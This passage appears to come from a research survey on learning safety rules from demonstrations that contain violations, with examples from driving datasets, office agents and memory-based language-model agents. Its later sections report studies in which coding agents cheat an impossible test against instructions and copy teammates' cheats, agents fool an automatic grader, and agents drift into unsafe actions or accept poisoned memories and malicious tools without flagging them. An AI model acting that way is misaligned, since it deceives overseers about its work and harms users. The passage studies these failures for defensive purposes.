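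Planted traces can take any of these forms. An attacker chooses them for their effect, so a few may do more damage than the same number of accidental ones. An attacker could even bias a dataset using only correct traces, in which case its contamination rate would still be zero. For example, hundreds of safe runs that all make a backup at the second step would support the accidental rule "back up at the second step".

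### Is the trace wrong, or the rule?

Suppose a driver crosses a solid line to avoid a child who has run into the road. The trace breaks the rule "never cross a solid line", but most people would want an autonomous car to do the same. The trace is sound, and the written rule lacks an exception. But if the driver had plenty of room to brake, the exception shouldn't apply, and the trace is faulty. A learner can tell these situations apart only if the record includes the child.

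Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020), in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, show how many exceptions an ordinary rule can have. They translated German rules for dual carriageways into LTL, giving each rule a premise that states when it applies. Their ban on passing on the right doesn't apply in acceleration lanes, in lanes that branch off, in dense traffic, or on non-motorway roads in built-up areas. Without these exceptions, a driver who lawfully passes a queue on the right would look like a violator. They also had to define "dense", and chose at least eight other vehicles within 20 metres, so the same manoeuvre with only seven nearby is a violation.

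The law can also contradict itself. German law gives traffic on the main carriageway the right of way, but also requires drivers to let others merge in turn where a lane ends. Esterle and colleagues found nothing in the traffic code that makes the second rule an exception to the first. A driver who obeys one rule may break the other, and the fault then lies in the specification.

A reckless run that happens to end well can be wrongly labeled safe. Suppose the office agent deletes a folder without first backing it up, and nobody ever needs the files. A supervisor who looks only at the outcome would label the run safe, but the label is wrong because the run breaks the staff's rule about the order of actions. That rule gives the agent better guidance than the alternative "never lose a file that somebody needs", which this run obeys, because the agent has to act before anyone knows which files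 they will need.

Traffic researchers also identify dangerous interactions that don't end in a crash. *SinD 2.0* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2026) is a dataset of drone recordings from six intersections in four Chinese cities. It counts an interaction as safety-critical if a collision was less than three seconds away or if two road users passed through the same place less than three seconds apart. Its 22.8 hours of recordings contain 32,682 such interactions, about 40% of the total.

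If the constraint is soft, it may be impossible to say which run is contaminated. The earlier limit of one deletion without a backup per 20 runs on average allows five such deletions in 100 runs. If there are six, the dataset as a whole breaks the rule, but there is no reason to blame any one of the six deletions more than the others.

The hardest case is an illegal habit that everyone shares, such as driving slightly too fast. *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* (2022) found that drivers in the Waymo Open Motion Dataset frequently departed from the speed limit and did not strictly keep a safe distance. The paper suggests using this knowledge to shape the rewards of autonomous vehicles so that they drive more like people.

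Kurenkov, Marvi and colleagues (2024), in *Traffic and Safety Rule Compliance of Humans in Diverse Driving Situations*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They note that road accidents kill more than 1.19 million people a year, mostly through human error, and recommend filtering undesirable driving out of some datasets. The same speeding trace is evidence for the group that wants a car to fit in with other drivers and contamination for the group that wants it to drive better than they do. More data can't settle this, because it only shows how people drive, so a regulator or manufacturer has to choose the true specification first.

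Esterle and colleagues remark that a violation rate close to 100% would probably mean that their formula was wrong. This is a sensible way to catch programming errors, but the rate would be just as high if everyone habitually broke the rule.

### How often drivers break written rules

Kurenkov and colleagues measured four large driving datasets against fixed thresholds. The table gives the share of tracked road users beyond each threshold, using the training part of a dataset where there is one:

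| Dataset | Faster than 14 m/s | Speeding up or braking by more than 6 m/s² | Less than 2 seconds from a collision | Over a solid line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argoverse 2 | 6.32% | 11.66% | 0.42% | 0.78% |
| Lyft | 4.48% | 9.57% | 0.05% | 0.16% |
| nuPlan | 1.32% | 1.32% | 0.00% | 0.88% |
| DeepUrban | 3.01% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.04% |

Some of these recorded violations never happened. The Lyft data include speeds of almost 100 metres per second (360 km/h) and cars more than three metres over a solid line. Kurenkov and colleagues attribute the speeds to sensor noise and the line crossings to errors in the vehicle's recorded direction or size. DeepUrban, which was recorded by drones, contains almost no extreme acceleration, so much of the third column is probably noise as well.

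Other driving counted as a violation may have been legal. The speed threshold corresponds to an urban limit of about 50 km/h, so it would also flag a car driving legally on a road with a higher limit. The last column counts every crossing of a solid line, including any made to avoid a child.

Li and colleagues report much higher rates at Chinese intersections. At one site in Chongqing, 18% of motor vehicles ran a red light. At another Chongqing site, 53% crossed a solid line just before the stop line, compared with 21% at the Tianjin site. Among bicycles and other non-motorised vehicles in Tianjin, 42% ran a red light. Li and colleagues labelled these violations automatically by comparing each path with a map and the signal times. They warn that any errors in the map or the tracking carry over into the labels, and a large manual check is still to come. If a line is slightly out of place on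 the map, many careful drivers at that site will seem to have crossed it.

The choice of denominator matters too, as it did in the office example. In recordings of merging traffic from Germany and China, Esterle and colleagues found that about one lane change in four left too little room for the car behind. When they divided the same violations by the full recording time, the rate was negligible, because their formula treats a lane change as an instant. Drivers followed the car in front too closely about 8% of the time in the German data and 4% in the Chinese data. An earlier study had found far fewer violations of this rule, and Esterle and colleagues attribute the difference to the one-second reaction time in their own formula.

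### Describing a fact and judging a violation

People could also label each trace themselves, without a formula. The labels then depend on what people are asked to decide. *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) tested this with four invented codes: a dress code, a school meal policy, a building's rules for dogs and guidelines for online comments. Each code prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in a meal.

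One group of participants never saw the code. They only stated whether each feature was present, and the researchers counted an item as a violation if a participant found at least one feature. Another group read the code, decided whether the item broke it, and then selected the features that justified their decision. Each code had 2,000 images or texts, and 20 people labelled each item in each condition. Logically, both procedures should give the same result.

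The descriptive labels from the first group implied more violations than the normative labels from the second. The gap averaged under 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 for meals and dogs. The difference was statistically significant for 37.8% of the individual meals. Telling people what the descriptions were for, such as choosing clothes for an office, did not remove the gap. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when a mistaken verdict could harm someone.

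The gap also affected models trained on the labels. When tested against people's verdicts, models trained on descriptive labels were less accurate and wrongly predicted more violations. The loss of accuracy was as large as that from adding 20% to 40% label noise or discarding 50% to 95% of the training data.

For the office agent, the two questions would be "did it delete anything without a backup?" and "did it break the rule?" If the agent had deleted a temporary file, a supervisor might answer yes to the first and no to the second. If the true specification is what the staff endorse, the first question produces wrong labels, which tend to make the learned rule too restrictive, while demonstrations that violate the specification tend to make it too permissive.

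The more lenient verdicts may not always be right. Balagopalan and colleagues consider it an open question whether people should establish the facts first or start with a judgement. The gap may also be smaller for agents, because it is usually easier to tell whether a backup exists than whether a vague feature such as "high skin exposure" is present, and a supervisor has less reason to be lenient with a program than with a person.

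### Why contamination comes in clusters

The contamination rate doesn't show whether errors occur independently, and often they don't. One tired supervisor can mislabel a whole afternoon of runs, and a faulty logger can lose every backup. The differences between the Chinese intersections suggest that driving errors cluster by place.

AI agents that share their work can also copy violations from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with a test that no correct solution could pass. The instructions forbade writing code to fit the test, but agents could report that the test was faulty. In many of the experiments, they could also read a file of their teammates' submissions, each marked "accepted" if it had passed the tests and "rejected" if not.

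When working alone, 7% of agents cheated. In teams, 94% of those who saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. The effect depended on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

Almost every label a rule learner got from such a file would be reversed, because the faulty test accepts cheats and rejects correct code. Better labels would help the learner but would not stop agents from copying the cheats. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them also cheated.

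Many copies of one model with the same instructions can also produce a cluster of violations without any contact. In the first round, before they had any teammates' work to read, 33% of the agents in teams cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence in their instructions saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of the agents working alone with that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with only 4 of 68 agents in teams without it.

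Vaid placed one cheater in each of 12 networks of 256 agents to see how far the cheating would spread. Every agent could see the code of six neighbours. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When the agents moved on to a second problem, however, all 3,055 submissions followed the rule.

Contaminated examples can also cluster in time. The technology site tbreak describes 100 research agents that shared a library of knowledge. They had solved 37 problems honestly when one agent found a way to fool the automatic grader, and this exploit helped clear the remaining 34 problems in 27 minutes. Someone who sampled only the early part of a log of their work would find hardly any contamination.

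Agents that cheat together may not be copying each other. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses a case in which agents exchanged exploits on a message board. They probably would not have found the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. Vaid's team experiments are stronger evidence of copying, because they gave the same model different records to read. A working company can rarely make such a comparison from its logs, and cheating would cluster in them whether the agents copied each other or were already inclined to cheat.

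Clustering makes the amount of contamination much harder to predict. Suppose 10 teams each contribute 10 runs, and every run has a 10% chance of being contaminated. If the runs are independent, the chance that more than 20 of the 100 are contaminated is about 0.08%. If each team's runs are either all clean or all contaminated, the chance is 7%, although the expected number is still 10. If a learner has a tolerance threshold of 20%, contamination would almost never exceed it in the first case, but would do so in about one of every 14 datasets in the second.

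## How unsafe demonstrations change the learned rule

The argument that unsafe demonstrations produce unsafe rules is short:

1. The learner treats demonstrated behaviour as permitted.
2. Some of the demonstrated behaviour is unsafe.
3. No other evidence corrects the learner.
4. The learned rule therefore permits unsafe behaviour.

Records of drivers running red lights and of agents breaking company policy show that demonstrations are often unsafe. The learning method determines whether the learner treats unsafe behavior as permitted and whether anything corrects that error.

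Neider and Gavran's search must permit every trace labelled "safe". Ammons, Bodík and Larus's tool drops rare transitions and so permits only common behaviour. Gallego's EPO-Safe learns from warnings instead of demonstrations, so the argument doesn't apply to it. Counterfactual KKT is an intermediate case. Zhang and colleagues penalise its network for marking an expert's step as forbidden but don't rule this out, so strong evidence from elsewhere could in principle outweigh a few unsafe steps. They tested the method only with demonstrations that obeyed the constraint.

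Other evidence can also expose an unsafe demonstration. Suppose a careful driver makes a detour around one cell of a map, and a careless driver goes straight through it. If every other cell on the direct route is known to be safe, the detour implies that this cell is unsafe, but the careless drive implies that it is safe. No map satisfies both, so the program of Chou and colleagues would find no solution. The user would know that something was wrong, but the program couldn't identify which driver was at fault.

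People can also supply the correction directly. The learner in Papadimitriou and Brown (2024), *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models*, receives ranked groups of demonstrations and allows for violations of different severity. An unsafe demonstration in a low-ranked group helps reveal the constraint, but only if somebody has noticed the violation.

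Even when the argument holds, an over-permissive rule does harm only if the agent has a reason to use the extra permission. It often does have one, because people tend to break safety rules to save time or effort, and an agent rewarded for speed has the same incentive.

The next four cases are illustrations with invented numbers. They show how differently four kinds of learner respond to the same problem.

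### One violation and a learner that must fit every trace

Suppose a supervisor mistakenly labels "list, read, delete", one of the five office runs in the earlier table, as safe. This run violates the real rule, "no deletion before a backup", so Neider and Gavran's search can no longer return that rule. It instead returns "not next $d$", a formula of size 3 that fits all five labels but bans deletion only at the second step.

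Further runs with correct labels could eliminate "not next $d$", but they could not recover the real rule while the wrong label remained. If one of those runs repeated "list, read, delete" with the label "unsafe", no formula would fit both runs, and the search would never stop.

A learner that has only safe traces loses the real rule in the same way, but it may keep part of it. With weak until, the backup rule has size 4. Adding "or next $d$" gives a formula of size 6 that also accepts runs with a deletion at the second step. If the one violating run was "list, delete", a learner with a size limit of 6 could return this formula and keep the rule for most other runs. With a limit of 5, it would have to return another formula, which might not include backups. A low limit helps prevent accidental rules but leaves less room to treat a violation as an exception.

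If each run independently has probability $p$ of being a violation, the chance of at least one violation in $n$ runs is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If 1% of runs violate a rule, the chance that the data contains at least one violation is 63% for 100 runs and 99% for 500. Collecting more data therefore makes a learner that rejects any rule violated in the data more likely to drop this one. To keep the chance below 5% with 500 runs, no more than about one run in 10,000 could be a violation.

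Clustering the violations makes an exact learner less likely to lose the rule, although it makes a learner with a fixed tolerance threshold more likely to fail. Suppose the 100 runs come in ten batches, and each batch has a 1% chance of consisting entirely of violations and is otherwise clean. The average contamination rate is still 1%, but the chance of any violation in the dataset falls to 10%, from 63% when violations are independent. An exact learner loses the rule after one violation, so nine more in the same batch make little difference.

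### A soft constraint that weakens gradually

In the two-route model, the robot earns a reward of 10 for the forbidden shortcut and 8 for the detour. Scobee and Sastry's original method would drop the ban after a single demonstration of the shortcut. The neural version by Anwar and colleagues gives the shortcut a feasibility $\zeta$ between 0 and 1 that can rise gradually as more demonstrations include the shortcut.

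Let $p$ be the share of demonstrations that take the shortcut. Training settles when the policy takes the shortcut equally often, because the two terms of the gradient then cancel. With $\beta=1$, the policy's odds of taking the shortcut are $\zeta e^{10}$ to $e^{8}$, or $\zeta e^2$ to 1. Setting these equal to the demonstrators' odds gives

$$\zeta=\frac{p}{1-p}\,e^{-2}.$$

This leaves out the extra term that pulls $\zeta$ towards 1, which would weaken the constraint further. The last column of the table applies the same feasibility to a new task in which the shortcut earns 12 instead of 10:

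| Demonstrations that take the shortcut | Fitted feasibility | Policy takes the shortcut, original task | Policy takes the shortcut, new task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.003 | 2% | 13% |
| 20% | 0.03 | 20% | 65% |
| 50% | 0.14 | 50% | 88% |
| 80% | 0.54 | 80% | 97% |
| 88% | 1.00 | 88% | 98% |

The learned constraint disappears when demonstrators take the shortcut 88% of the time, because the model predicts that an unconstrained expert would take it at that rate. Below 88%, demonstrators avoid the shortcut more often than their reward explains, so the learner infers a constraint to account for the difference.

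On the original task, the policy breaks the rule exactly as often as the demonstrators did. The new task gives it a stronger incentive to break the rule, and a contamination rate of 20% leads to violations in 65% of runs. A developer who tests a learned constraint only on the original task would therefore underestimate the damage.

An engineer could make the constraint hard again by forbidding everything with a feasibility below 0.5. The shortcut would then stay forbidden until about 79% of the demonstrations took it. That threshold depends on how much the shortcut earns. If it earned only 9 during the demonstrations, the ban would fail at 58%, because the model would predict fewer experts taking the shortcut in the first place.

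### A safe set that stretches to include an unsafe driver

CoCoRL, the method of Lindner and colleagues, permits every mixture of the demonstrated policies. In the earlier example, one driver averaged 4 seconds of speeding and no tailgating per trip, and another no speeding and 6 seconds of tailgating. Suppose the true limits are 5 seconds of speeding and 6 of tailgating, so both drivers are safe. Then a third driver, who averaged 20 seconds of speeding and no tailgating, joins the dataset.

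The permitted set was a line between two points, and it is now a triangle. CoCoRL permits an equal mixture of the second and third drivers, which has 10 seconds of speeding, twice the limit. About 70% of the triangle's area is over the speeding limit. An agent that earns more reward the longer it speeds would choose the corner at 20 seconds and copy the unsafe driver exactly.

Adding a thousand careful drivers would not shrink the triangle, because only its outermost points determine its shape. The contamination rate is therefore a poor measure of the damage in this case. The theorem guarantees that every permitted policy is safe only if every demonstrated policy is safe, so a single unsafe demonstration removes the guarantee.

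Averaging provides some protection, because each point in the set represents a driver's average over many trips. If a driver speeds for 20 seconds on one trip and not at all on 49 others, the average is 0.4 seconds per trip, well within the limit. Since the limit applies to averages, this driver is safe under the specification. But if the program treats every trip as a separate driver's, the one bad trip becomes a corner of the permitted set. The safety of the learned rule can therefore depend on whether the dataset records who was driving.

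### An approval given in haste

Ma and colleagues expect some of AutoSpec's labels to come from users' verdicts on borderline calls, which are probably the calls a hurried user is most likely to get wrong.

Suppose the current rule flags every deletion unless a backup exists, and it classifies 40 unsafe and 60 safe runs correctly, so its $F_1$ is 1. In one of the unsafe runs, the agent deleted a draft without a backup. If the user hastily approved that deletion, AutoSpec counts the run as a false alarm, and $F_1$ falls to 0.987.

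If the predicate library includes "the file is a draft", and none of the other 39 unsafe runs involved a draft, AutoSpec can add the exception "unless the file is a draft". That brings $F_1$ back to 1, so AutoSpec adopts it. The agent can then delete any draft even if it has no backup, including the only copy of a contract the company is still negotiating.

Correct labels on similar runs can prevent this. Suppose five of the 40 unsafe runs involved drafts:

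| Labels on the five runs | $F_1$ without the exception | $F_1$ with the exception | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 approved, 4 rejected | 0.987 | 0.946 | AutoSpec keeps the rule |
| 3 approved, 2 rejected | 0.961 | 0.972 | AutoSpec adds the exception |

In effect, AutoSpec adds an exception to a rule if users approved most of the runs that the exception would cover. If users approved three similar deletions and correctly rejected two, AutoSpec adds the exception. A single approval is enough when there are no rejections, so rare situations are the most vulnerable.

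If the user had set AutoSpec to stop at a score of 0.95, it would have left the rule unchanged in both rows of the table. It would have done the same if the labels had been right and the rule wrong.

### When an inefficient expert makes safe behaviour look forbidden

A demonstration can also mislead a learner without breaking any rule. If an expert passes up a better option out of inefficiency, a reward-based method will treat that option as forbidden.

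Chou and colleagues allow for this with a margin $\delta$, but the user has to choose it. In the earlier example, where the demonstration had a cost of 10, a margin of 25% made every route with a cost below 8 count as unsafe. If the demonstration's cost was actually 50% above that of the best safe route, the best safe route has a cost of about 6.7, and the program wrongly classifies it as unsafe, along with any other safe route with a cost below 8.

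*Constraint Inference in Control Tasks from Expert Demonstrations via Inverse Optimization* (2023) reports a more encouraging result. It compares ten planned trajectories for a simulated robot arm with the paths the arm actually followed. The actual paths were no longer optimal, because the planning model did not match the robot's dynamics exactly, but the method could still infer the constraints effectively. However, the planned trajectories were optimal under the model. Constraints are harder to infer from an expert who always takes an unnecessarily long path, because averaging over more demonstrations doesn't remove the error.

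Inefficiency does not threaten the safety of CoCoRL's permitted set, because the guarantee by Lindner and colleagues doesn't require optimal experts.

One trace can cause both errors. Suppose the office agent reads every file twice and then deletes a folder without a backup. A learner that assumes the expert is optimal and safe may infer that reading each file only once is forbidden and that skipping the backup is allowed. These mistakes concern different actions, so they do not cancel out, and the resulting agent would be slow and still lose files.

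### An experiment with violating trajectories

*Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* contains an early direct test of unsafe demonstrations. The researchers made simulated experts take random actions while recording the demonstrations, which produced datasets where 20%, 50% or 80% of the trajectories contained at least one violation. For HalfCheetah, a violation meant moving further back than position −3.

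They compared four learners:

| Learner | How it infers the constraint | Violations on HalfCheetah with the standard demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| GACL | Trains a network to tell expert steps from the policy's steps, and subtracts a penalty from the reward | 0% |
| BC2L | Trains a classifier to tell expert trajectories from the policy's, and uses it as a constraint | 47% |
| MECL | Uses the maximum-entropy method of Anwar and colleagues | 40% |
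| VICRL | Estimates a probability distribution over constraints instead of a single one | 0% |

As the share of violating trajectories grew, the learned policies broke the constraint more often and earned less reward before doing so. GACL and BC2L were the most vulnerable. MECL was the most robust, but its performance also fell sharply when 80% of the trajectories were violating.

The last column of the table shows that even without the added violations, MECL's policy broke the constraint in 40% of test runs, while GACL's never did. MECL changed least as the data got worse, but its policy was already unsafe. A developer with a fairly clean dataset might still do better with a learner that is more sensitive to bad data.

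MECL's resistance fits the two-route model, in which the learner still recovers a constraint as long as the demonstrators break it less often than their reward would predict. But the experiment doesn't confirm that explanation, because its robots broke the rule by acting at random, not to gain reward as the two-route demonstrators do. Random actions also make a demonstration less efficient, so the experiment mixes unsafe behaviour with the inefficiency discussed above. A single unsafe step also made a whole trajectory count as violating, so the share of unsafe steps may have been far below 80%.

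When the researchers added random disturbances to the robots' movements instead of to the experts' actions, MECL and BC2L sometimes learned stricter constraints rather than looser ones, and their policies had fewer violations. In small grid worlds, most of the recovered constraints were also larger than the true ones. Moderate contamination could therefore go unnoticed if a learner was already too strict.

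Unsafe behaviour can also loosen a rule before any learning starts. For the benchmark's highway simulation, which is based on recordings of German drivers, the researchers considered speed limits of 30 and 35 metres per second. In many scenes the car's recorded starting speed was already above 35, so no policy could have complied, and they chose 40 metres per second (144 km/h) instead. That was sensible for a benchmark, and many German motorways have no speed limit, but a manufacturer that adjusted its safety limits this way would be adopting the drivers' habits as its specification.

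In their later survey, Liu and colleagues still describe reliable inference from fixed datasets as an open problem. They report that results depend heavily on the proportions of expert, violating, and safe but inefficient trajectories.

### Agents that learn from their own runs

Some language-model agents store summaries of past runs and consult them in later tasks. In effect, they learn from their own demonstrations, usually without anyone checking whether those runs were safe. The runs may be labeled by whether they passed a test or how a customer rated them, neither of which measures safety.

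In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested what happens as such memories accumulate. A coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B spent three rounds fixing software bugs and summarised its strategies. The researchers then gave it requests for harmful code, with and without these summaries. It refused 99.4% of the requests without the summaries and 54.4% with them, and the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The summaries came from ordinary programming tasks, so their advice on how to complete tasks probably made the agent less inclined to refuse, rather than giving it an unsafe example to copy.

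A second experiment, by Shao and colleagues, more closely resembles learning a bad rule. They wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each of which gave the agent a history of actions and feedback, followed by a new request. In one, the history favoured reassurance, and the agent told a user with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply. Across the seven models tested, an average of 71.8% of responses were unsafe, compared with none when the models had no memory. Telling the models to treat memories as references rather than rules reduced this to 51.4%, which suggests that the responses were unsafe partly because the models trusted the memories too much. But the researchers wrote the histories themselves, so these figures don't show how often such memories arise in normal use.

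The researchers also followed a simulated customer-service agent for 100 rounds, testing it every ten. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. In the logs, they found that the agent had granted an unreasonable refund between rounds 50 and 60 and received a high rating. It then began to associate refunds with good ratings. This resembles the exact learner that loses its rule after one violation, although a language model is not formally required to fit every trace. The result comes from one scenario with ten test questions, and the explanation depends on the researchers' interpretation of the logs.

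Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Remembering More, Risking More*, found similar problems in tests that included newer models. They first ran an email agent on an Enron employee's mailbox. The number of violations rose over time, but it also rose for an agent without memory, because the emails became more sensitive as the company approached collapse. The researchers therefore switched to a fixed set of test requests and repeated them with progressively longer memories. They counted a violation as memory-induced only if the agent behaved safely without memory and they could trace the unsafe content to something the agent had retrieved.

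For office assistants at a simulated medical practice and university registry, the violation rate generally rose as memory grew. It reached roughly 30% to 50% with memory designs that searched the whole history, but often stayed between 10% and 20% with one that kept only recent exchanges. The trend remained when the stored exchanges were reordered, so their content mattered more than their order. The researchers chose requests likely to cause violations, so the rates in everyday use would be lower.

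Some of these violations did not come from unsafe demonstrations. In one example, an assistant processed two authorised emails about severance payments of £15,000 and £25,000. It summarised them as a range for European staff, which turned two individual decisions into a general policy. When a third employee asked what to expect, it promised £20,000. Removing unsafe demonstrations would not have prevented this, because both emails were legitimate.

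Al-Tawaha and colleagues also tested agents that keep their memories in plain text files. In a typical case, the agent writes a script to check a system's health and leaves itself a note about how to run it. Later it follows the note and exposes passwords. The researchers kept the note the same and varied only the amount of routine, harmless material around it, from nothing to 20,000 tokens (word fragments). Violations rose in all seven combinations of model and platform. Claude Opus 4.6 showed the smallest increase, while GPT-5.4's violation rate reached 10% on one platform and 30% on the other. None of the agents pointed out that the behaviour was unsafe, so a company relying on them to report bad entries in their own memories would have received no reports in this test.

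Deliberate contamination has similar effects. *MemEvoBench* (2026) covers 36 types of risk in seven domains and exposes agents to a mix of harmless and misleading memories, unreliable tool outputs and biased feedback. Safety declined substantially in the models tested, even with fixed safety instructions in the prompt. Shao and colleagues tested a related danger, that of agents adopting software tools from public sources. The most cautious of six models refused only 7% of 371 tools with hidden malicious code, and 69% when explicitly told to check for safety. Deliberate contamination also makes the earlier probabilities unreliable, since they assume that violations occur by chance.

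## Learning methods that tolerate bad traces

An exact learner has to fit every trace, so a single wrong label can make it lose the backup rule. The simplest remedy is a tolerance threshold, the share of training traces that the learner may misclassify. A threshold protects a rule from occasional bad traces, but it also allows the learner to ignore some correct ones.

### Hard conditions and soft labels

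*Learning Linear Temporal Properties from Noisy Data* (Gaglione, Neider and colleagues, 2021) adds a threshold to Neider and Gavran's search. The conditions on grammar and on the meaning of the operators stay hard, so every solution must meet them. The conditions from the labels become soft, and each has a weight. A solver for weighted maximum satisfiability (MaxSAT) then finds a solution that meets all the hard conditions and maximizes the total weight of the soft conditions it meets.

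The loss of a formula $\varphi$ is the total weight of the traces it misclassifies:

$$\ell(\varphi)=\sum_{u\ \text{misclassified}}\Omega(u),\qquad\sum_{u}\Omega(u)=1.$$

Here $\Omega(u)$ is the weight of trace $u$. If 100 office runs all count equally, each weighs 0.01 and the loss is the share of runs that the formula misclassifies. The program starts at size 1, finds the formula with the smallest loss at that size, and moves to the next size if the loss exceeds the threshold $\kappa$. Gaglione and colleagues prove that no formula smaller than the one the program returns meets the threshold.

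They tested the method on 148 samples of 12 to 1,000 traces, generated from common LTL patterns. For a noisy version of each sample, they flipped up to 5% of the labels at random. Each search had 15 minutes:

| Learner | Timeouts, correct labels | Average formula size, correct labels | Timeouts, 5% noise | Average formula size, 5% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 36 | 3.76 | 124 | 5.96 |
| Threshold 0.1% | 47 | 3.47 | 130 | 4.89 |
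| Threshold 5% | 27 | 2.86 | 87 | 2.95 |
| Threshold 10% | 26 | 2.59 | 40 | 2.54 |

With noisy labels, the exact learner must keep enlarging the formula until it also fits the wrong labels, and it ran out of time on 124 samples. If at most 5% of the labels are wrong, the true rule has a loss of at most 5%, so a learner with that threshold never needs to search for formulas larger than the true rule. A threshold of 0.1% did not have this benefit, because it allows only one error in a sample of 1,000 traces and none in a smaller one.

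The experiment measured running time and formula size but not whether the learner found the true rule. When the labels were correct, the average size fell from 3.76 to 2.86 at a threshold of 5%. These averages come from different samples, because they can cover only the searches that finished. But any formula smaller than the exact learner's result must misclassify at least one correctly labelled trace, so the tolerant learner was probably discarding parts of true rules.

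Gaglione and colleagues also built a faster learner that combines small formulas in a decision tree. In its fastest setting, it timed out on only 38 of the noisy samples, but its formulas had an average size of 56.55, far too large for most people to check.

### When the threshold lets everything through

Suppose the office staff have correctly labelled 100 runs, 97 safe and 3 unsafe. The rule "allow everything" misclassifies only the 3 unsafe runs, so its loss is 3%. A learner with a threshold of 5% accepts this rule, and the agent may then delete anything. Unsafe runs are usually rare, so this is likely to happen in practice.

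Gaglione and colleagues encountered the reverse problem while building their decision trees. In a sample with 1 positive and 99 negative traces, "forbid everything" was good enough. They responded by giving each class half of the total weight, and the same weights work in the basic search. Each of the 97 safe runs then weighs $0.5/97$, or about 0.5%, and each of the 3 unsafe runs weighs $0.5/3$, or about 16.7%:

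| Mistakes the rule makes | Loss with equal weight per run | Loss with equal weight per class | Accepted at 5% with class weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allows all 3 unsafe runs | 3% | 50% | No |
| Allows 1 unsafe run | 1% | 16.7% | No |
| Forbids 9 safe runs | 9% | 4.6% | Yes |
| Forbids 10 safe runs | 10% | 5.2% | No |

The learner must now catch all three unsafe runs but may block up to nine safe ones. Most people would prefer this balance for an agent that deletes files. The weights also help when some demonstrations contain violations. If a supervisor had mistakenly approved a few of the 97 runs, the true rule would lose only about half a percentage point for each.

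The opposite mistake, labelling a safe run as unsafe, raises the true rule's loss much more. If one of the 3 runs labelled unsafe was safe, the true rule has a loss of 16.7% and the learner rejects it. At a threshold of 5%, the learner can tolerate one such mistake only if the sample has at least ten runs labelled unsafe.

Even with balanced classes, the search can return a rule that fails only in unusual situations. Suppose 60 runs are safe and 40 are unsafe. In 37 of the unsafe runs the agent deletes a file at the second step, and in the other 3 it deletes one later. No safe run has a deletion at the second step. The accidental rule "no deletion at the second step" misclassifies only those 3 runs. Its loss is 3% with equal weight per run and 3.75% with equal weight per class, both within the threshold. The real rule is larger, so the search stops before reaching it. A developer could reduce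 this risk by collecting more runs with late deletions, or by lowering the threshold if the labels are reliable.

In general, a threshold below the contamination rate can exclude the true rule, and raising the threshold admits more accidental rules. Developers therefore need to estimate the contamination rate, which is hard when violations come in clusters. They also have an incentive to set the threshold too high. In the test, searches finished far more often with a threshold of 10% than with a lower one.

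A threshold on misclassified traces does not help a learner that has only safe traces and looks for the smallest formula, because "allow everything" already fits all of them.

### Records that may be wrong

A tolerance threshold lets the learner ignore bad traces, but if the logger lost only one entry, most of the trace is still good evidence. Fahim and colleagues published a method in July 2026 that tries to keep that evidence by considering what the correct record might have been.

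The user chooses a bound $k$ on the number of wrong true-or-false entries in a trace. For each recorded trace, the program lists every trace of the same length that differs from it in at most $k$ entries. A formula fits a trace labelled safe if it accepts at least one trace on the list, and fits a trace labelled unsafe if it rejects at least one. The program then looks for a small formula that fits enough of the recorded traces, with a threshold on how many it may fail to fit.

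In the earlier example, the office logger lost the mark for a backup, so a run labelled safe looked like a violation. With $k=1$, one possible correction restores the mark. The corrected record satisfies the real rule, so the damaged record is no longer evidence against that rule.

The same flexibility can hide a real violation. If the agent never made a backup and a supervisor wrongly approved the run, the record looks the same, and the program can add a backup that never happened. The program still keeps the real rule, but its account of the run is false.

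More seriously, the program can change every safe trace to suit a bad rule. None of the five correctly labelled office runs in the earlier table starts with a deletion. The formula "$d$", which requires a deletion at the first step, therefore rejects all the unsafe runs as recorded. Each safe run satisfies it after one change, the addition of a deletion at the first step. With $k=1$ and corrections allowed anywhere, this formula of size 1 fits all five labels. The method counts the traces that no correction can fix, but not the corrections a rule needs. A version that penalised each correction would favour the real rule, which needs none here.

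Fahim and colleagues let the user name statements that must appear in the formula. That wouldn't solve the problem in this example, since "delete or back up at the first step" mentions both actions and fits just as well. Limiting corrections to entries that the logger is known to lose would help more in general. It would also save time, because a trace with 15 steps and two statements has 30 possible single corrections but nearly 32,000 sets of up to four.

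The researchers damaged traces from ten test cases and compared the learned formulas with the true ones. Four cases concerned an air conditioner and six used common LTL patterns. By their account, the method recovered part of the structure in nine of the ten cases, but none of the learned formulas was equivalent to the true rule:

| True rule | Rule learned from damaged traces |
|---|---|
| If the room is hot and occupied, the air conditioner is on at the next step | If the air conditioner is on, the room is occupied (in three of four cases) |
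| $x_0$ never happens | $x_0$ does not happen at the first step |
| Once $x_1$ happens, $x_0$ holds from then on | Whenever $x_1$ happens, $x_0$ holds at that step |

In the second row, a complete ban became a ban on the first step alone. The tolerant learner of Gaglione and colleagues did worse on the same traces and returned "$x_0$ always happens". The new method was also slower, taking up to 73 seconds while the comparison methods took at most about 8. Fahim and colleagues call their results preliminary. So far, the results support treating damaged records as a separate problem, but they are weaker evidence that anyone has solved it.

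### Uncertainty from scarce data and from bad data

Some ICRL methods return a range of possible constraints instead of one. This seems well suited to contaminated data because the learner could respond cautiously when its uncertainty about a demonstration is high, though whether it does depends on what the uncertainty measures.

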